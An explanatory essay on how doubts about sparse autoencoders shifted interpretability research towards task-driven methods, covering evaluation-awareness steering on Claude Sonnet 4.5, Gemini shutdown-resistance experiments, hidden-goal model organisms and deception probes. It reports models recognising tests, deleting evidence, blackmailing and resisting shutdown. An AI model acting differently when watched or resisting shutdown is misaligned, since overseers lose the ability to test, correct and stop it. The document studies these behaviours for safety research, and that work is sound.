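# How doubts about sparse autoencoders changed what newcomers were told interpretability could achieve

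## Sparse autoencoders and what newcomers were promised by mid-2024

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain what a neural network does by working out what its internal numbers represent and how it computes one from another. The network is usually a language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Many researchers do this work for AI safety, since a developer who could read a model's internals might notice deception that isn't visible in its answers. In 2023 and 2024 the leading method was the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In those years the field was also a popular way into AI safety research for students, career changers and people from other sciences.

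Tests in 2024 and 2025 then found that sparse autoencoders often performed worse than simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to work that starts from a concrete task, while the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, set a goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. Dated documents can show whether all this changed what newcomers were told, but it is much harder to find out whether it changed how many people entered the field, or which people. Both questions require knowing what the method did and what its proponents were telling beginners up to about the middle of 2024.

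### Activations, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. The obvious way to interpret a model, asking what each entry or "neuron" responds to, mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

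The usual explanation is superposition. In this literature, a feature is a concept or property of the text that the model represents with its own direction in activation space. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each piece of text involves only a few features, the small overlaps between directions rarely cause much interference. So a model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, but as a result a single neuron takes part in representing many unrelated concepts.

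Someone who already knows which concept to look for can find its direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations for texts labelled as having or lacking the concept. A probe takes little work to train, but it shows only that the information is present at that layer, not that the model uses it. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gave an example from image recognition. Shortly before the layer where a network forms a dog-head detector, it has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and someone who trains a probe on that earlier layer will find a "dog detector" that the network has not yet built.

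Researchers use steering to check whether a model uses a particular direction in its activations. They add the direction to an activation, or subtract it, while the model runs and see how the output changes. If adding a supposed "French" direction makes the model answer in French, later layers evidently respond to something along that direction.

Identifying a model's features doesn't show how they connect. A circuit is a set of features plus the connections through which the model computes some of them from others. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explained a well-known example in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. Suppose a text already contains the name "Neel Nanda" and the token "Neel" appears again. One part of the model tags every token with the token before it. Another part, called an induction head, locates the token tagged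 "Neel", which is "Nanda", and raises the probability that "Nanda" comes next.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe requires someone to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels at all, and that was a large part of its appeal. It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes a strength for each entry in the dictionary: a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction $d_i$ by its strength $f_i$ and adds everything up, plus a constant vector $b$, to give a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

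$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small, on average over a very large number of activations:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The sum is the sparsity penalty, which discourages having many entries active at once, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this version. It multiplies each strength by the length of its direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions to match.

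Both Anthropic papers call the dictionary entries "features". "Latent" is a safer word, because the loss does not measure whether an entry matches a concept used by people or by the model. A toy case shows how an entry can fail to match a concept.

Take a model whose activations have only two numbers, and suppose some text produces the activation (3, 4). The dictionary contains latents along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and the constant $b$ is zero. The autoencoder can write the activation exactly in two ways:

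- with the latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), at strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty sum of 7;
- with the single latent along (0.6, 0.8), at strength 5, for a penalty sum of 5.

The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so only the penalty matters, and training moves towards the single latent. In fact 5 is the lowest sum any exact reconstruction could reach, because the point (3, 4) lies at distance 5 from the origin and arrows of length 1 cannot get there with strengths that add up to less. (Training would really shave the strengths a little and tolerate some error. With $\lambda = 1$ the best single-latent loss is 4.75 at strength 4.5, against 6.5 for the best pair. The ranking is the same.)

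Now suppose the first number in this model tracks whether the text is in French, the second tracks whether it is a contract, and later layers read the two independently. If the training data contain many French contracts, activations near (3, 4) will be common, and the autoencoder can reduce its penalty considerably by giving the combination its own latent. A person who looks through the texts that activate this latent will see one French contract after another and label it "French contract". The label describes the texts correctly but is wrong about the model, which by assumption computes with "French" and "contract" separately. To get the lower penalty, the encoder also has to keep the (1, 0) latent inactive on this activation, so the latent that looks like "French" will miss French contracts.

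There is a real worry, which the method's developers raised themselves, that the sparsity penalty pushes too far and combines things the model stores separately. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one of their dictionaries that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical prose. They considered whether the penalty had caused this, but on balance thought the combined latents were at least partly genuine, since a model that stored "the" and "physics" separately could only add their effects on the next word, while a combined feature allows a sharper prediction. The loss cannot settle the question, but evidence that played no part in training can help, especially what happens to the model's output when a researcher switches a latent off or forces it on.

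### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in October 2023, tested sparse autoencoders on about the smallest language model that still had the problem. The model was a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with one layer and 512 neurons in the part under study. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of the model's activations, and did most of their analysis on an autoencoder with 4,096 latents.

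Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the model's training tokens, but it made up 81% of the tokens on which one latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Setting that latent to a high value made the model produce Arabic script. One author scored latents and neurons for interpretability on a scale that ran to 14, without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form even a hypothesis about it, while the median for samples from latents was 12. The team also randomly shuffled the model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting latents tracked single tokens, and the team could make little sense of the rest. This is decent evidence that the original latents reflected something the model had learned and not merely the statistics of the text.

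It is less clear how much of the model this explained. When the team replaced the layer's activations with reconstructions from the 4,096-latent dictionary, the model kept 79% of the layer's predictive benefit. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. The authors advised readers to treat these figures with great caution, partly because they expected that explaining each further part of the remainder would take more and more latents.

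Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) pursued the same approach to superposition in parallel with Anthropic, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Bricken and colleagues credited earlier interim reports by Lee Sharkey and others with singling out sparse autoencoders first. In a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, Nanda reported replicating the core result on an open-source one-layer model. He found that a significant fraction of latents were interpretable, but that more than half of all latents belonged to a cluster of very rarely active latents. Nearly all the latents in that cluster shared one encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

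The big open question was whether the method would scale. In *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, its post for general readers, Anthropic wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models now felt like "engineering rather than science". According to the accompanying paper, an autoencoder with a hundred latents per neuron, on a layer 10,000 neurons wide, would have about 20 billion parameters, and training it might cost more than training the model it was supposed to explain.

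*Scaling Monosemanticity* followed seven months later. It studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling at the time and whose size it did not disclose. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the largest dictionary's latents never became active across ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. The share of these dead latents was 35% in the middle dictionary and 2% in the smallest.

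The latents that did work were much richer than those from the one-layer model. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they held this latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent was active on many kinds of programming error. Forcing it on made the model report an error in correct code, while forcing it strongly negative made the model predict the output that faulty code would have given without the bug.

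Other latents seemed to concern topics relevant to safety, such as deception, flattery, power-seeking and biological weapons. In one small case study, Templeton and colleagues told the model to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do, and the model answered that it had. A latent for internal conflict was active just before that answer. When the researchers set this latent to twice its maximum activation, the model instead output the word and an explanation that it could not forget things. The result understandably excited people, but it came from a single prompt, which the researchers chose because it reliably produced the false answer.

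The baselines in these papers matter because Google DeepMind's team later concluded that simpler methods generally worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. In 2023 the main comparison was with neurons, which nearly everyone in the field already thought were a poor unit of analysis. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues also compared latents with linear probes in a few cases. They built each probe by subtracting the activations on one or more negative examples from those on positive ones, using the same few examples they had used to pick out the latent. They could not interpret the resulting directions, and in most cases could not steer with them. The comparison is fair for someone who has a handful of examples and no time, but it is weak evidence about probes trained on a proper labelled dataset. Templeton and colleagues restricted their claim to this "few-shot"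 setting and wrote that "it remains to be seen whether this is a compelling advantage in practice". Their better argument was that a team trains a dictionary once and gets millions of directions, some of them for things nobody would have thought to probe for, like the internal-conflict latent.

The result reached a general audience within days. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that researchers had mapped portions of the "mind" of an AI, and that the work could lead to systems that are easier to understand and control.

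### What beginners heard

A student choosing a research area around this time would very likely have come across Nanda, who made video walkthroughs of papers, wrote beginners' guides and mentored junior researchers through MATS (then SERI MATS), a programme through which many people enter AI safety research. In the interview with The Inside View, he said he was drawn to the field because powerful systems that nobody understood were spreading and a tiny subfield around Chris Olah was making progress. The subfield also had so few people that he could "in a year be one of the top researchers". By 2023 he estimated that the field had 30 to 50 people. He told anyone who wanted to get in early to hurry, joking that the field would be solved the next year, but its youth was a serious selling point.

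Newcomers were also promised that the field was easy to enter. Nanda and Smith's guide to prerequisites said that people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need. Their list covers linear algebra, basic probability and calculus, Python, some machine learning and a thorough grasp of the transformer. A suggested first goal is to fit a linear regression in a free online notebook, and the hard exercise is to write and train a tiny version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The list doesn't include a graduate degree, and they think anyone who has the basics should just jump in. Sparse autoencoders were also easy to start with, because Nanda had released two trained ones with a tutorial, so a beginner could start interpreting latents without training anything.

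In the interview, Nanda also said he hoped to take at least one more round of MATS scholars and told listeners to watch for the programme's next advertisement. He added that scholars spent much of their first month working through his public getting-started guide, so people could begin straight away.

Quick feedback was implied more than promised. Nanda said his most productive way of working was to take a system that confused him and plot things, or follow up whatever looked odd. Anthropic compared the work favourably with neuroscience because researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. These advantages are real, and they let a beginner get results on the first afternoon, but checking whether the results are right is harder. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single metric for whether an autoencoder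 was working, comparable to test loss in ordinary machine learning. They had found nothing satisfactory and described themselves as, to some extent, "wandering in the dark".

The most ambitious part of the message was the prospect of complete understanding, which *Interpretability Dreams* stated most clearly in May 2023. Olah argued that, for safety, one would like to be able to say that a model will never lie or never manipulate its users. Machine learning researchers ordinarily measure average performance on familiar kinds of data, which is little guide to the worst case in an unfamiliar situation. But if researchers had every feature in a model, they could list them all and so perhaps account for everything the model could do. The obstacles were superposition and the size of modern models. A newcomer who read the two Monosemanticity papers alongside that essay could naturally have concluded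 that the first paper had overcome superposition and the second had begun to address size.

Nanda's own argument for interpretability relied on the problem of deception. He told The Inside View that a capable model that merely tells people what they want to hear could behave exactly like an honest one and differ only in its internal algorithm. He expected that at some point interpretation might be the only way to tell them apart.

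These texts come from one very active mentor and one company, so they cannot represent every university reading group or career adviser of the period. However, such groups were reading work by this mentor and this company.

The same texts also contained many warnings. Olah called his ideas "extremely speculative and uncertain", conceded that the essay might seem grandiose, and gave the plan for safety a significant chance of failing. Templeton and colleagues described their work as very preliminary and cautioned against reading much into the existence of a deception latent, because knowing about lies is different from telling them. Anthropic later wrote that scaling up from the one-layer model had posed a scientific risk as well as an engineering challenge. The researchers admitted, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that they had found only a small subset of the model's concepts, and that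 finding a full set would take vastly more computation than training the model had. This last point is awkward for the programme in *Interpretability Dreams*, which depends on having the full set.

Most of the warnings concern whether full understanding is possible. Fewer consider that a plain probe might do the practical jobs just as well. When the interviewer from The Inside View mentioned Collin Burns, who had worked on detecting lies with simple linear methods, Nanda said that such work was easy, scalable and efficient and seemed to reveal something real, but lacked a detailed explanation of why it worked. He described mechanistic interpretability as "big if true", said it was worth trying but might completely fail, and asked people not to count on the field to solve the problem.

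## The case for task-driven interpretability

By July 2025 Nanda, who was running Google DeepMind's team for mechanistic interpretability, no longer hoped that such work would fully reverse-engineer AI models. According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him that month, Nanda now thought that if researchers could pick up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, that should help people muddle through, as long as they also used other techniques.

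In December the Google DeepMind team published its full argument in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Over the previous year the team had moved from ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer models completely or nearly so, towards what it calls pragmatic interpretability. A pragmatic project starts from a safety problem, measures progress on a task and uses the simplest method that succeeds. The goal is to make AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) go well, and the team asked researchers who share that goal to join it.

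### Why the team changed course

Interpretability research had already proved useful without anything close to a full account of the models involved. Researchers had discovered that language models sometimes plan ahead, and that they represent whether they know any facts about a given person or thing. They had also helped explain some worrying behaviour in real models. The team thinks a network contains some legible structure, which drives the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It attributes the successes to the legible structure. Researchers have made little progress on the rest, which the team is willing to ignore or merely put bounds on.

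Near-complete reverse-engineering, however, still looked far off. Sparse autoencoders leave a reconstruction error that shows no sign of disappearing, and larger dictionaries keep capturing concepts that smaller ones left in the error. Causal experiments are hard to interpret because when a researcher disables one component, others may take over part of its job, making it look less important than it was. Modern models also increasingly work by writing long chains of reasoning and calling external tools, which spreads the algorithm over many runs of the network. The team doesn't rule out that more time and investment would overcome these problems.

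The best-supported part of the argument is that researchers easily fool themselves, and the team's main example is its own work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately a dictionary reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a lower error, still well above zero, would let anyone do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) told a conference audience that he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

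The team learned much more once it asked what people could do with the dictionaries. Simpler methods generally worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, although sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. The team therefore gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, judging them useful but not useful enough to justify the field's investment. We can't know how much faster the work would have gone if it had started with tasks, but reconstruction scores alone seem unlikely to have led to this conclusion.

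Better tasks had also become available. The team points out that before 2025, models hardly ever showed that they recognised a test. Newer models do, and they show other behaviour that safety researchers had mostly discussed in theory, such as reward hacking (getting a high score in training by a route the developers did not intend). Researchers can also train a "model organism", a model with a deliberately planted flaw such as a hidden goal, and then check an investigation's findings against that flaw.

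The argument for task-driven interpretability has two premises, that making AGI go well is the main priority and that research should pay off within about ten years. Google DeepMind thinks either premise is enough to motivate some of the approach. It particularly values work that pays off within two to five years, so the approach will seem less urgent to people who are confident that AGI is decades away.

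### How a pragmatic project runs

A project begins with a goal that matters for safety, which the team calls a North Star. One example is to stop models from acting differently when someone is testing them. The goal concerns future models, which nobody can study yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models. For the example above, they could take a current model that behaves differently under test and try to suppress the difference. If success on the task wouldn't make the researchers believe that they had moved closer to the goal, they need another task.

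The problem should also suit people who know how to work with a model's internals or investigate puzzling behaviour. Often these skills aren't needed, because an ordinary fix such as better training data is enough. Models' ability to detect that they are being tested is a good problem for these skills because realistic tests take a lot of work to produce. For example, models can detect when another language model wrote the test's text.

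Then the researchers try the easy methods: prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, linear probes, steering, and prefilling (writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue). The team recommends spending a few days on these before trying anything more complex, even if the researchers chose the problem because they expected only an internal method to work, since they may be wrong about that.

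Researchers should develop a new method only after they have tried the standard ones on the task, found that they fall short and worked out why. The new method then has to beat them as baselines. A project by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, whom the DeepMind team supervised through MATS, followed this course. Its North Star was to control what a model learns from further training when the data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For the proxy task, they trained on data in which every example had the cue and tried to stop the model from learning it, without changing the data. Several ideas failed before they succeeded by removing the directions for the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. The team doesn't object to complexity in itself, and says it would be delighted if ambitious reverse-engineering led to a complicated method that verifiably worked.

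For projects that start from curiosity instead, the team adds a time limit. The researchers pick a setting likely to resemble future systems in some important way, follow whatever looks interesting, and check in after a fixed period, ideally two weeks. By then they should be looking for a task to confirm what they think they have found. If they want to continue without one, they get a single extension.

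Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin's MATS project shows how a project can end with a task. They compared a reasoning model, which has extra training in working through problems in writing, with the base model it was built from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the starts of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model backtracks with "Wait". When given the "Wait", the base model continued fairly well, which suggested that it could already backtrack but did not do so at the right times. So they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. This result tests their explanation without interpretability vocabulary, which the team insists on. A vector that changes how often a model commits blackmail in a test scenario is better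 evidence than a latent with a plausible label.

### How a proxy task can mislead

The team warns that people who optimise too hard for a proxy will fit its quirks and miss the underlying problem. Its example is a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now" in a model's reasoning. The detector would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically.

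Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, and the model wrote an admission before 95 of them. Detector A detects only the admissions, so it catches those 95 lies. Detector B detects something about deception itself, but noisily, and catches 85% of lies with or without an admission. Researchers who rely on the benchmark will choose A. On a later model that never writes admissions, A will catch nothing, while B might still catch some lies. The benchmark has only five lies that could reveal this difference, the ones without an admission, and B should catch about four of them and A none. A second test set made up only of such lies would show clearly which detector works without admissions.

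*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) turns this into a general objection. Success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also solve the proxy but fail on the goal. Pragmatists therefore still assume that they have identified structure in the model that matters beyond the proxy, which is the assumption they hoped to avoid. The logic seems right, but in practice the paper accepts interventions and stress tests as evidence, and Google DeepMind already asks researchers to attack their own proxies and test on different data. In the lie-detector example, a stress test is enough, and nobody has to understand either detector. The objection is stronger when nobody has thought of the rival explanation, because then nobody knows which stress test to run.

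The team acknowledges weak proxies in work it admires. In one exercise, researchers had to discover a hidden goal that their colleagues had trained into a model. They had access to a dataset that included a small fraction of obviously suspicious documents from that training. Some of the winning solutions amounted to a fancy search through the dataset, an approach that may not work on a model whose hidden goal arose naturally.

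### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The DeepMind team's motivating example comes from Anthropic. According to DeepMind, the misalignment rate on Anthropic's existing alignment tests dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested), the rate rose to about 8%.

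Both numbers come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company's report on the model's testing, where they have a narrower meaning. The 0% comes from 100 "honeypot" prompts, invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. More than 80% of the time, the model said that it might be in a test, and it misbehaved on none of the prompts. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model might also recognise tests without saying so.

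The researchers assembled 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were latents from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one of these, they took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario." and subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario." They then steered the model away from each direction in turn.

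Every direction made the model talk less about being tested. Some also led to misaligned actions. The most effective direction did so 8–9% of the time, while most of the others did so 1–5% of the time or not at all. The well-known 8% figure is therefore the highest of 14 results, not an estimate of how the model behaves when it treats a situation as real.

As a control, the researchers steered with ten randomly chosen latents. These reduced the talk of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance. The control suits the ten latents being tested better than the prompt-pair vectors, because the random vectors had the same length as the tested latents' vectors, while Anthropic did not standardise the length of the prompt-pair vectors.

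The older Claude Sonnet 4, without steering, misbehaved on about 11% of the same prompts, only two or three more prompts than Sonnet 4.5 in its worst case. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, steering raised Sonnet 4.5's misbehavior from zero cases to one or a few, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. On a test about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained "a portion, but not all" of the model's improvement over its predecessors. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, which may also help explain its perfect score. So DeepMind's statement that the tests "weren't measuring alignment; they were measuring evaluation awareness" goes too far. The news site Transformer took the more cautious view, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, that the results do not suggest a secretly misaligned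 model.

Steering may also have changed more than the model's view of its situation. In one transcript, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without reasoning about the deletion, and Anthropic thought steering might simply have made it reason worse. The vectors could also represent something about ethics as well as recognition of tests. Anthropic considered this unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour, but couldn't rule it out. Google DeepMind raised the same problem and also doubted that it explained the result.

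DeepMind also draws a lesson about simple methods. In his talk, Nanda said that subtracting the difference between a single pair of prompts was what worked. It did work, but Anthropic's sparse autoencoder also contributed a good deal. The researchers compared latents in an early and a late version of the model and found that those for fake or fictional content had become more active on the misalignment tests. In a separate set of longer automated audits, Anthropic singled out two directions that made several kinds of bad behaviour more common: one of these latents and the fictional-versus-real prompt pair. These results fit DeepMind's general view that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering things but don't beat simple steering when researchers know what they want to change.

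### Why Gemini resisted being shut down

In the team's other main case, the researchers never looked inside the model. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, had reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The obvious worry was that the models wanted to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which appeared before the pivot post, investigates this in Gemini 2.5 Pro with a similar set-up.

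The model works through maths problems and runs a command to get each new one. On its third request it learns that the next request will shut it down, although it hasn't yet submitted any answers. The researchers counted the model as compliant only if it made the next request immediately. Even a brief look around the file system was a failure, so their measure is much stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage as a failure.

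They then read the model's reasoning. In the version that warned the model in advance, whenever it failed to comply, it had written that it needed to complete its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. This suggested that the only problem was that it was unclear which instruction took priority, so the team changed the instructions and ran 1,000 episodes of each version.

| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
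|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| The model must comply if a shutdown message arrives | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace this one after it is wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

The third version also told the model to keep running the command, because it had sometimes taken accepting a shutdown to mean doing nothing. With the same clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did not try to avoid shutdown in any of 500 samples. Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions caused the behaviour and that this environment offers little evidence of a drive for self-preservation, though it doesn't rule one out.

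The 100% figure depends on the exact wording of the prompt. Palisade's *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* describes a prompt that gives allowing shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction", and reports that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not always end it. DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's prompts in their own environment and confirmed that they worked less well. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. It reports that behaviour varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction. Oddly, models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions. Models may also have detected that the set-up was artificial. In 89% of the failures that remained after the advance warning,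 Gemini questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

One commenter thought the study had missed the point, because the worry is that a model works out for itself that a shutdown would obstruct its goal. The commenter argued that an explicit order could override this reasoning without showing that it was absent, and that nobody can write an order against every harmful shortcut. A member of the team replied that the results fit a model that is merely trying to finish its assigned task, and that he no longer saw them as evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation. The experiment is evidence against a drive strong enough to defy clear orders, but it can't distinguish a confused model from one that reasons its way to resistance and gives in when told to.

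The case is a good argument for simple methods. Internal methods would have been expensive on a model of that size, and the team learned a lot by reading and rewriting text. *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a follow-up from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, is a replication done within one week. Its author thought the most interesting open question was whether resistance would return under greater pressure even with DeepMind's clarified instructions.

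### Lindsey's more exploratory approach

Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic, which produced DeepMind's favourite example, doesn't really follow DeepMind's method. Google DeepMind asked Lindsey to contrast the two approaches, and reports that his team picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries everything (latents, probes, steering, prefills) until it understands what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

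The evaluation-awareness work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model committed more blackmail. More blackmail would not have been a sensible target, because the researchers needed the misalignment rate as a measure, and tuning their vectors to raise it would have made it uninformative. They could safely try to reduce the model's talk of being tested, but that was not a reliable enough guide, since several vectors eliminated such talk without producing any blackmail.

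Christina Lu's MATS project with Lindsey started from an even vaguer question about the nature of "the Assistant", the character that a chatbot plays. The group spent a month or two without a definite goal before finding a main direction of variation in the activations that seemed to track this character. It then settled on a measurable task, which was to test whether keeping the model's activations high along this direction makes it harder to manipulate without making it less capable. DeepMind admits that the project might have gone nowhere if the group had tried to set such tasks at the start.

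DeepMind attributes the team's success partly to good research taste and partly to early access to new frontier models, where there is a lot to discover by chance. It thinks that these advantages justify looser rules and that most of its readers have neither. That may well be true, but it makes the showpiece of the pragmatic approach weak evidence for setting the task first. It is better evidence for careful checks at the end, which both teams want. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a good example of such a check. Researchers inserted a concept into Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The insertion might have made the model say yes to everything, so they made the same insertions before unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The number of yes answers did not rise.

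### What the team concedes, and whom it addresses

Google DeepMind accepts that undirected basic science may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that a strict time limit may sacrifice some of them. Its members disagree about how much of this work the field should do, but they agree that some researchers should do it. They also find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. But they claim that researchers do more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies, because many enjoy it most, and so the next researcher to choose a direction should probably choose a pragmatic one. Critics answered that important discoveries seldom come from people who plan for impact.

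The team asks people who already do interpretability research, in companies and universities, to consider before their next project what their North Star is, whether it really matters for safety, and whether their proxy task is a good one. It also asks them to check that the project uses what interpretability researchers do well, and suggests that they do something else if it doesn't.

### Results since the pivot

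Probes, one of the simplest methods, are the clearest practical success. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes safety monitoring as a common use of probes in production, citing work from the same year by János Kramár, a co-author of Nanda's, and colleagues. So companies run probes on models that people use, while ambitious reverse-engineering has no comparable use. But this doesn't show how much harm the probes prevent.

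Anthropic investigated evaluation awareness again before releasing Claude Opus 4.5. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a MATS project in which Hua and his colleagues trained models to act differently under evaluation. This addresses a weakness of the Sonnet 4.5 audit, because researchers who trained the models to behave this way know what steering should reveal.

A neuron-level method has also outperformed the simple steering vector. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) compares steering with changes to selected neurons on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to AI agents. A steering vector made from 16 pairs of prompts reduced how often the model voiced a suspicion of being tested only from 14% to 11%, while its refusal rate fell from 31% to 23%. At a similar refusal rate, the neuron method suppressed such remarks far more.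 DeepMind had written that there were surely better methods than steering, and that the only way it knew to find them was to keep working on proxy tasks. The paper seems to have found one this way, using plain neurons. But the comparison measures what the model says about tests, and in Lindsey's experiments a vector could suppress such remarks without changing how the model behaved.

The other signs are mostly of activity and recognition. Joshua Engels and his colleagues at DeepMind have published the fourth of their informal research updates. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) already lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda, although the label is loose, since the names under it include Lee Sharkey and Dario Amodei. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the approach as an established programme, but the two successes it cites, control over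 refusals and over evaluation awareness, date from 2024 and 2025, before the pivot post. Success on these tasks is meant to carry over to much more capable models, but nobody can say yet whether it will.

*Pando* (2026) most directly tests the advice to try prompting first. It is a benchmark of models trained to explain their decisions faithfully, give no explanation or give a misleading one. It compares each internal method with a prompting baseline given the same number of queries. When the explanations were faithful, prompting did as well as every internal method or better. When they were missing or misleading, most internal methods still didn't help, but gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input or the computation affects the output, helped somewhat. This supports DeepMind's order of work, since prompting is the easier method and was sufficient when explanations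 were faithful. It also means that prompting is least reliable on models that conceal their reasons, the models that first drew many safety researchers to interpretability.

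## The goal of detecting most model problems by 2027

While Google DeepMind's team was losing confidence in sparse autoencoders, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for more people and money for interpretability. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

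### What the goal covers

The goal is Anthropic's. Amodei wants other companies and the wider scientific community to work on interpretability too, because that would improve the odds, but he sets no target for them. He names no consequence in the essay for missing the date.

The goal is loosely worded. Detecting a problem is less demanding than explaining or fixing it. "Most" allows some misses, and Amodei doesn't say whether a dangerous problem counts for more than a trivial one. He gives no number for "reliably". He doesn't define "model problems" either, although elsewhere in the essay he says a full check-up of a model should find tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), and the model's general cognitive strengths and weaknesses.

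People often describe the goal as a promise that Anthropic will "understand" its models by 2027, which is a much bigger claim. A linear probe that detected nearly every lie would count towards the goal but leave almost all of the model's computation unexplained. Full reverse-engineering is a longer-term scientific aim. The essay contributes to the confusion by also saying that the field has been trying to build a kind of MRI scanner that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

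Strictly, "by 2027" means by the end of 2026, but many people would use it to mean any time in 2027, and Amodei's essay doesn't specify which. Either deadline is years earlier than a forecast in the same essay, where he says he would bet strongly that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5–10 years, between 2030 and 2035. The two dates are compatible if the 2027 goal sets a lower bar, such as detecting most problems in the models of that time. Otherwise, Anthropic was aiming to succeed several years before its chief executive predicted. Companies often set targets like that, but a newcomer should not have read 2027 as a prediction.

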